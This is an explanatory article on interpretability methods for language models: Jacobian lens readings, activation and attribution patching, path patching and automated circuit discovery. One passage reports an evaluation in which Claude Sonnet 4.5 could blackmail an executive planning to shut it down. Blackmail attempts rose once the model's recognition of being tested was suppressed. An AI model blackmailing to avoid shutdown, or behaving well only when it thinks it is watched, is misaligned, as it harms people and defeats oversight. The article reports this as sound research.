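In the simplest experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When they ran the prompt again and swapped the state's values along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors at every token position, the model answered "Rugby". For example, a state with 5 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby" would end up with 1 of "Soccer" and 5 of "Rugby", and everything outside those two directions would stay the same.

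Across fourteen categories, such a swap brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials, although none of the items had been in the top ten before. This is partly expected, because a lens vector is built to be a direction that makes the model more likely to output a word. A direction from another source might have worked just as well.

To test this, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens. For soccer, they took the model's state just before its reply to "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically held only 6–7% of the vector's variance, and a part outside it. Swapping along the inside part brought the target into the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the outside part.

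They ran a similar test on two-step facts. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so this is stronger evidence than making the model name a different sport. The table gives the success rates for both tests.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: target in the top five | Two-step facts: new answer ranked first |
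|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the concept's J-space values held at their original level | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the outside part mostly works by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space.

In the naming test, though, the researchers scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so its scaling factor was roughly four times larger. The comparison therefore shows that the J-space part has far more effect per unit of length, but not how much each part contributes in an ordinary run.

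The lens vector for "spider" might also contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. The researchers checked this by comparing the layers at which swaps took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked about 17% earlier than swapping the answer, which we would not expect if the intermediate swap were just a weak version of the answer swap.

The swaps are not reliable across subjects. The researchers also exchanged one country, month, animal or number for another across sixteen kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The appropriate answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength. At normal strength, country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number swaps in none. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector. The model may handle small numbers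 outside the J-space, or it may store them along directions that don't match the lens vectors for number words.

### What the lens misses

The lens has a direction only for concepts that are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so the reader has to guess the rest. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by averaging the states that precede a longer word. The resulting vectors handled words of up to four tokens, but they sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The lens also gives an unordered list, so if it shows "spider", "legs" and "eight", we don't know how the model relates them.

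The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Those layers may not contain anything the model could express in words, or the average Jacobian may be a poor guide so far from the output. The researchers don't know which. Some readings in the middle layers also make no sense, and the researchers don't estimate how often this happens.

A Jacobian is also a first-order approximation, so it describes small changes, and the average doesn't describe any particular prompt exactly. Nanda expects these approximations to matter more for interventions than for reading. A slightly wrong direction can still rank the right word first, but if we use it to remove or swap a concept, we change some unrelated content and leave part of the concept in place.

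### Attempts to replicate the results

The original experiments used Claude models, whose weights are not public, so outside researchers have had to test the method on other models. One attempt, on GPT-2 small and medium, failed. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens gave the model's own next token a worse rank than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text when fitting the lens improved the token's typical rank in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400, but the logit lens still did much better.

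This result provides little evidence about the main claim, because Gurnee and colleagues had also found the Jacobian lens worse at predicting the next token. The GPT-2 test did not cover unspoken intermediate steps. It did measure how well the lenses predicted tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have had an advantage, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. GPT-2 is also one of the models on which the logit lens works best, so there was less to correct. It is still unclear whether the Jacobian lens is useful on models this small.

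Nanda and two colleagues tried to replicate the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, with a lens fitted on 25 prompts. The tests with multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated. Swapping the item the model had chosen had a weak but positive effect. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, and Nanda says the cause could be mistakes in the replication or a weaker model. On two-step facts, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. He suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

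Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated. That seems somewhat generous, since the multi-step experiments, which he had found most convincing in the original, failed or gave unclear results. The readings themselves are easier to reproduce. *J-Space* tested a version of the spider prompt on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. The Jacobian lens had "spiders" at the top in layers 22 to 24, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers similar readings for Qwen, Gemma, Llama and GPT-OSS models.

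### A causal map, but still an observation

Applying the lens does not change the run, so it is an observational method as defined above. But its matrix comes from measured effects on the output, so the lens is less likely to pick up information that the model stores but never uses. The lens still doesn't show that the model uses a concept on the current prompt, because those effects were measured on other prompts.

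Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" along the lens vectors. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the swap changed the answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" had appeared in the lens readings about equally often in both tasks, so one could not tell from the readings alone that only the first task depended on it. The lens can also miss information that the model is using. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right places, but no character counts appeared in the readings.

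The effects of intervening along lens vectors can be hard to interpret. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that the model's recognition of the test had prevented some of this behaviour. Nanda points out that removing the directions may just stop the model from writing the words, which then changes everything it writes afterwards. He still expects some real effect, because the original model never attempted blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test.

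An intervention that does not rely on the lens can help check its readings. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers then changed each value using differences between average states from other sums. Changing the 21 altered the answer only around 71% of the way through the model, changing the 42 only around 79%, and changing the 49 only in the last few layers. The three numbers had reached the top of the lens's readings at these same depths.

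## Activation patching: swapping an internal state to measure its effect

A lens can show that a middle layer's state contains "Mary", but not whether the model would answer differently without it. Activation patching tests this. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal state, substitutes it for the matching state in a run on another prompt, and measures how the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the first prompt was about the Eiffel Tower, and the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third in the layer-20 state at the word "Tower". Copying that state into a prompt about the Colosseum changed the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris".

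### Where the method comes from

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the routes by which a cause has its effect. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and the model's output.

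One case study measured gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, the study kept "nurse" in the prompt but set the neuron to the value it takes for "man". For the direct effect, it changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". These comparisons are possible because a model can process the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas doctors can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Much of the bias ran through relatively few components.

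Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the same operation that year, under the name interchange intervention, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They used it to test whether BERT, an earlier transformer, followed a particular algorithm when judging whether one sentence implies another. The algorithm works out how two words are related (elms are trees) and reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". If BERT stores the relation in a certain vector, replacing that vector with one from an example with the opposite relation should flip the answer. They tried every pair of their 2,678 examples at one location, about 7 million swaps. The prediction held for every pair within several subsets, the largest with 98 examples. Chance would be very unlikely to produce subsets this large, but they cover only a small part of the data.

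Meng, Bau and colleagues popularized the method under the name causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. They then restored one internal state at a time to its value without the noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers recall facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

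### The three runs

For the store prompt, a patching experiment could go as follows:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the researcher saves its internal states. The right answer is "Mary".
2. **Corrupted run.** The model processes a similar prompt with a different answer. If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the right answer becomes "John".
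3. **Patched run.** The model processes the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one state, such as one head's output, with its value from the clean run. Everything after that point is computed from the altered state.

The measure is usually the logit difference (LD), here "Mary" minus "John" in all three runs. Researchers scale it so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery of the clean result:

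effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 1.5 in the patched run. The patch raises the difference by 4.5, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 6, so the effect is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. The effect is below 0 if the patched run favours the wrong name even more than the corrupted run does, and above 1 if the patch raises the difference past its clean value.

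The effects of different states don't have to add up to 1. These two prompts differ in a single token, so restoring that token's embedding gives an effect of 1. Restoring the last layer's residual stream at the final position also gives 1, because the model computes its answer from that vector alone. Restoring each position at each layer in between shows the route that the difference between the prompts takes to the output.

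Activation patching traces only the effects of the difference between the two prompts. A head that makes the model predict a name rather than another kind of word has the same effect on both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model depends on it heavily.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, called noising, by putting a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the answer breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Noising tests whether the state it replaces is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising, which puts a clean state into a corrupted run, tests whether that state is sufficient to restore it.

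Two small circuits show the difference. In each, components A and B are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The first circuit's output requires both components, while the second's requires only one.

| Patch | Output needs A and B | Output needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A in the corrupted run | B is still off: no effect | A is enough: answer restored |
| Break A in the clean run | A is missing: answer broken | B is enough: no effect |

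The results for B are the same. Only restoring states would miss both components of the "and" circuit, and only breaking them would miss both components of the "or" circuit. Patching A and B together would reveal both components in either circuit, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

Restoring a component successfully can also make its role look larger than it is. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron activates when both words are present there. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, because its clean value includes the head's effect. Restoring the head alone does not restore the answer if the corrupted prompt also lacks "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising therefore finds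 a cross-section of the circuit rather than the whole circuit, where a cross-section is a set of states that all the relevant information passes through.

### How the corrupted prompt changes the result

Replacing "John gave" with "Mary gave" in the store prompt changes both the correct name and whether it is the first or second name in the sentence. If we also swap the names at the start, the correct name is again the first one, and only its identity differs. Patching a head that encodes "copy the first name" would have an effect in the first comparison but not in the second.

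*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compares two ways of corrupting a prompt: adding random noise to the embeddings, as in causal tracing, and replacing words with similar ones. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise produced a clear peak in the patching effect in the MLP layers around layer 16. Replacing words produced a peak two to five times lower, which hardly stood out.

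Zhang and Nanda also patched each attention head of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, corrupting only the repeated name. Both methods found only one of the three name mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When they instead corrupted the two names at the start of the sentence, nearly every variant of the method found all three. So a null result for a head may only mean that the corruption left the head's information intact.

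The effect of noise also depends on the amount added. Meng and colleagues report that causal tracing is robust to different noise settings. But Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still give the right answer, in which case patching has no lost performance to restore.

Part of the peak in causal tracing comes from patching several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda compared this with patching the same layers one at a time and summing the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers, the joint patch gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high, respectively. The layers may well interact, but then the result applies to the whole window, not to its central layer.

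In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) let an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 choose prompts and design its own patching experiments to work out what the components of known circuits do. Its explanations matched the published ones about as well as those of a version that was given results from randomly chosen prompts. This is only weak evidence that the choice of prompts doesn't matter, because Claude showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses.

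### How the metric changes the result

Measuring an effect as a change in probability can hide or exaggerate it. If a head adds 2 to a token's logit, it multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4. That looks negligible on a prompt where the probability rises from 0.1% to 0.7%, but decisive on one where it rises from 20% to 65%.

Probability also can't fall below zero, which makes harmful components hard to find. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the correct name from the original prompt had an average probability of only 3%, so no patch could lower that average by more than three points. One of the two heads known to push against the correct name therefore fell below their detection threshold, but measuring the logit difference revealed both.

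The choice of metric also affects the claim about factual recall. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by replacing words, the MLP effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times as large as those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. When they used noise and measured logit difference, the effect at the last token was smaller, at 0.77 times that at the middle tokens. The special role of the last token is therefore much less clear than it appears from causal tracing alone.

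Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but it also has a flaw. If a patch destroys all information about the names, the model gives "Mary" and "John" equal logits. In the example above, the logit difference then rises from −3 to 0, for an effect of 3 / 6 = 0.5. The patch appears to restore half the behaviour, although the model no longer prefers either name. Looking at the two logits separately would show this, since the logit for "John" falls and the logit for "Mary" does not rise. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, which takes almost no extra computation once the runs are done.

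### Attribution patching: estimating every effect at once

Patching needs a separate run for every state. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model, has 2.7 billion neuron values to test, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a much cheaper estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is a component's value in the original run and a′ is its value on the other prompt. The gradient g measures how fast the metric changes with each coordinate of a. One forward pass on each prompt gives all the values, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so scoring every component takes three passes.

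Like the Jacobian lens, this is a first-order approximation, so it is reliable only for small changes, and patches are often not small. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), most of the error comes from leaving out the quadratic term. If the difference between a and a′ doubles, the estimate doubles but this error quadruples. One more calculation, measuring how the gradient changes along the patch, can supply the missing term.

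Kramár and colleagues found two situations in which the estimate misses important components. One is when attention is saturated. When only one key changes, the head's weight on that position follows an S-shaped curve as the score changes, and the curve is almost flat at both ends. If the score is 6 in the clean run and −2 after the patch, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the slope at 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

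The other is cancellation. Suppose a neuron adds 5.0 to the metric directly and subtracts 4.8 through later layers, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 4%, the estimated total becomes 5.0 − 4.992 = 0.008, and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

Their improved version, AtP\*, addresses both problems. It recomputes the attention weights exactly for every changed query and key and uses the linear estimate only for the steps after that, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To disrupt cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. In tests on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, most of the improvement for attention came from the first repair. The second matters less when one averages over many prompts, because the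 cancellation usually depends on the exact prompt.

Kramár and colleagues use these estimates to decide which components to patch. They patch the top-ranked components to find any whose effects were overestimated. To limit the risk of missing important components, they also patch random groups of the remaining ones and calculate how large an undetected effect could still be.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. Its rules treat parts of some nonlinear steps as constants. For example, they fix the scale in each normalisation, as one does when splitting the logits into contributions. GPT-2's MLP layers use the function x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and RelP holds Φ(x) fixed. In effect, it uses the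 average slope from 0 to x, which is less erratic than the slope at x. RelP requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

The RelP paper compares two estimates, attribution patching and RelP, with real activation patching on 100 pairs of indirect object prompts. Each cell in the table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

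| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better in every comparison across eight models except for attention in GPT-2 small, and the gain for MLP outputs was often very large. But on Qwen2 7B, the largest model tested, even RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62. An estimate that works on GPT-2 may not work on a larger model.

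The approximation can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.089, indistinguishable from zero, between attribution patching and real patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots. For one type of change to the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the real effect was negative. Both results concern whole layers, for which Kramár and colleagues had expected the linear estimate to be less reliable than for single heads or neurons.

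*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that even perfect estimates of each component's individual effect don't guarantee that the top components will reproduce the behaviour when patched at the same time.

### When other components compensate

Even exact patching can understate a head's contribution, because other components may compensate for its loss. When researchers disable a name mover head in GPT-2 small, backup heads that normally do little begin to copy the name. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar self-repair in *The Hydra Effect*, where later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference and others replace 1.4 of it, disabling the head lowers the difference by only 0.6.

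Heimersheim and Nanda reply that the remaining 30% of an effect is usually still visible. This is true for heads with large contributions, but the effect of a moderately important head could be lost among the small ones. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the amount of compensation varies a lot between prompts, so dividing the measured effect by 0.3 doesn't correct for it.

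A backup head is an example of the "or" circuit, so restoring a state in a corrupted run may reveal an effect that corrupting it in a clean run hides. Comparing the patching effect with direct logit attribution can also help. If a head contributes 2 logits towards the right name but removing it takes away only 0.6, something else is compensating. This comparison works only for components that write directly to the output. Kramár and colleagues point out that a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, however important it is.

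### When the patched state is unlike anything the model produces

If an intervention puts the model into a state that never occurs in normal use, we may learn little from its response about how it normally works. Setting a component to zero or adding random noise can do this. Zhang and Nanda tested for this problem by measuring the attention of the name mover heads. On clean prompts, the heads gave the right name an average weight of 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. With a replaced name, they attended as usual, but to the other person.

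The disruption also made restoration harder. Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that steer the name movers away from the wrong name. This recovered the full clean result (an effect of 1.04) with replaced names, but only 0.49 with noise. Noise even made one early head that helps with the task look harmful. These results support their advice to replace words wherever possible.

But patching between two normal prompts can still produce an abnormal mixture. One head may write "Mary" while the rest of the model is processing a sentence whose answer is "John", a combination that might never occur without the patch. Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that common interventions often move states away from their natural distribution. They distinguish harmless shifts, which don't affect later layers, from shifts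 that activate pathways the model doesn't normally use, so the size of a shift matters less than its effect on later layers.

### When a patch works through a dormant pathway

The risk is greatest when researchers patch a single direction within a state, often one they found by searching for the largest effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model never uses that direction for the task. The swaps along lens vectors in Sonnet 4.5 also patched directions, although the researchers had not found those vectors by searching for the largest effect.

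For example, a network with three neurons copies its input x to the output. An "unread" neuron holds x, but nothing later uses it. A "dormant" neuron is always 0, but connects to the output with weight 2. A "working" neuron holds x and passes it to the output with weight 1. We run the network on x = 1 and patch in values from a run on x = −1.

| Run | Unread | Dormant | Working | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
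| Original, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other input, x = −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Patch the unread and dormant neurons | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch only the direction halfway between them | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

Replacing both neurons entirely has no effect, as it should. Replacing only the value along the direction halfway between them turns the output into −1, as if we had found where the network stores x. The value along this direction changes with x because the unread neuron does. The patch writes part of that change into the dormant neuron, whose effect on the output then outweighs the working neuron's.

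This can happen in real models. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron space have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues found misleading directions of this kind in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. To check for them, they propose removing the part of the direction that the next matrix maps to zero. That part can't affect the output by itself, so if the patch stops working without it, the patch was probably using a dormant pathway.

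In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) show that some intuitive and desirable explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first point is a good reason not to reject a direction just because it fails the check. But a successful patch still isn't sufficient evidence, since patching succeeds in the three-neuron network along a direction the network never uses. It helps to patch the whole component as well. If that has no effect but patching one direction inside it has a large effect, as in the table, the claim that the model uses that direction needs further evidence.

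### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues wanted to confirm by editing that middle MLP layers store facts. They treated the second matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key k is the pattern of neuron values at the subject's last token, such as the end of "Space Needle". They searched for an output v that would make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, ROME, then changes W by adding a rank-one matrix:

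new W = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k)ᵀ

C measures how keys vary over ordinary text, and Λ is chosen so that the new matrix maps k to exactly v while changing other associations as little as possible. On a standard test, 99.8% of ROME's edits succeeded, but success on the edited sentence is unremarkable because ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6%. More impressively, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased prompts and mostly didn't affect other subjects. They carried over best when made at the middle layers where causal tracing had found the strongest effects.

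That agreement holds only on average across facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a given fact work better at the layers that tracing identifies for it. They found essentially no relationship. In one variant of the editing problem, the tracing results helped slightly to predict whether an edit would succeed, but the choice of layer was a far better predictor.

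One reply is that tracing finds states that carry information about the subject on the way to the answer, whereas an edit only has to add a signal strong enough to override the old one, which it can do from a layer that never stored the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer a related explanation, that a rank-one edit can work through the same kind of dormant pathway as a misleading patch. Meng and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If so, a successful edit at one of them would be weak evidence of where the original fact was stored.

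If this reply is right, causal tracing can still be used to follow information through a run, but successful edits don't confirm its results. An edit could insert a new fact at a layer that never stored the old one, so ROME's success would not be evidence that Meng and colleagues had found where GPT-2 XL stores its facts. Someone who only wants to change a fact would do better to try edits at several layers than to run causal tracing first.

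## Path patching: measuring the effect of one connection at a time

When researchers patch the output of a head in layer 3, every later component that reads the residual stream receives the new value. Activation patching therefore measures the combined effect of all the routes from that head to the output of the model. Path patching changes the value along only some of those routes, so it can show which later component uses that head's output.

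### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a small network computes b = a and then output = a + 2b. If we raise a from 0 to 1, b also rises to 1 and the output rises by 3. To separate a's direct effect on the output from its effect through b, we can give the new value of a to only one of the two computations that use it.

| Who receives the new value of a | a, as the output reads it | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
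| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone (activation patching) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Only the output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only b | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The direct effect of a is 1 and its indirect effect through b is 2. They add up to 3 because this network is linear. If the output were a × b, changing a along both routes would raise the output by 1, but changing it along only one would do nothing. Real models are nonlinear, so the effects of separate paths need not add up to the effect of the whole component.

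Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small completes the store sentence with "Mary". They chose a sender, which is one attention head, and a receiver, such as the query input of a later head or the final residual stream. The method then takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save its internal states.
2. Do the same for a prompt with three unrelated names in place of "Mary", "John" and the second "John".
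3. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the second prompt, and hold every other attention head at its original output. Record the value that reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and compute everything after it normally. The change in the logit difference is the effect of the connection.

Holding the other heads fixed blocks every route that passes through them. But the method recomputes the MLP layers, so a "direct" connection can still pass through them.

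### The Mary and John circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the connection from each head at the last token to the logits. Three heads had a large positive effect on the logit difference, and all three attended mainly to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, they multiplied the residual stream at various name tokens by each head's OV matrix and applied the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers. Two other heads, which they called negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

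Wang and colleagues next investigated why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". They made the name movers' queries the receiver and found four heads that influence them. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John". They called these four heads S-inhibition heads because they suppress attention to the subject of the sentence.

The S-inhibition heads pass on information about both the repeated name, "John", and its position, and the position has the larger effect. The researchers separated the two by replacing the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. When the altered sentences used unrelated names in the same pattern, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When they kept the same repeated name but reversed the order of the two opening names, it fell to −0.99, which means "John" now had the higher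 logit.

The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John", so the information about position must already be present at that token. Path patching into their values revealed heads that detect the repetition, and one more step revealed the heads that some of those depend on. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Number of heads | Role on the store prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", record that the preceding token was "John" |
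| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At "to", read the signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
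| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads while checking for missing parts. They expected the model to fail when they removed all three name movers, but the logit difference dropped by only 5%. When they ran path patching again on the damaged model, they found that other heads had taken over, an example of the self-repair that also complicates activation patching. The backup class is less well defined than the others. It consists of the eight heads above a 2% threshold that belonged to no other class, and only four of them behave much like name movers.

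### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues ran it without the other heads. They replaced each missing head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names, which removes information about who is repeated but keeps the grammar. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. They defined three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's 3.56.
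- **Completeness:** if we remove the same set of heads K from the circuit and from the model, the two should still agree. That is, |F(M without K) − F(C without K)| should be small for every K inside the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there should be a set K such that removing v as well as K changes F(C) noticeably.

Completeness matters because models can contain redundant mechanisms. If a model has two identical mechanisms and needs only one, a circuit that contains just one of them is perfectly faithful. But if we remove that mechanism from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. The minimality test also allows for redundancy, by measuring what a head contributes once other heads have been removed. For example, the circuit scores 2.28 with one previous token head removed and 1.31 with both removed, so the second head contributes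 0.97.

Every head passed the minimality test, although a few backup heads contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. The circuit also did well on the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes, but a search for the most damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Those sets mixed heads from several classes, and they could not interpret them.

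A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. But removing whole classes of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. So a good faithfulness score alone is not enough to tell which circuit is the better explanation.

The circuit did support a successful prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of prompts on which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. An extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this test without the circuit.

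### Testing many paths at once

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of complete paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f and g computes

output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

The input x appears four times, so there are four paths. To test the claim that only some of them matter, we feed the original text into the copies of x on those paths and a different text into the other copies. If the claim is right, the output does not change.

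They applied this to induction, which means continuing a sequence that has occurred before, in a model with two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the standard account by Elhage and colleagues, a head in the first layer records the preceding token. An induction head in the second layer uses these records to find what followed the current token last time, and copies it. The simplest version of this account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means no better than ignoring the induction heads and 100% means the same loss as the original model on every token. Allowing the other first-layer heads to pass on information about the token at their own position raised the score to 48.6%.

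These scores are much lower than the 87% for the Mary and John circuit, but they come from a stricter measure. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the absolute error on each token of ordinary text, so errors in opposite directions could not cancel. Wang and colleagues instead compared averages on one type of sentence.

### Searching for circuits automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search. ACDC starts with every connection in the model and moves from the output back towards the input. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection at a time with its value on a corrupted prompt. If this increases the KL divergence from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes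 the connection; otherwise, the connection stays.

One test of ACDC used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections (counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately), and all 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand. On the Mary and John task, ACDC missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference. These heads work against the right answer, so removing them improves the metric, and ACDC therefore discards them. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found them only at very low thresholds.

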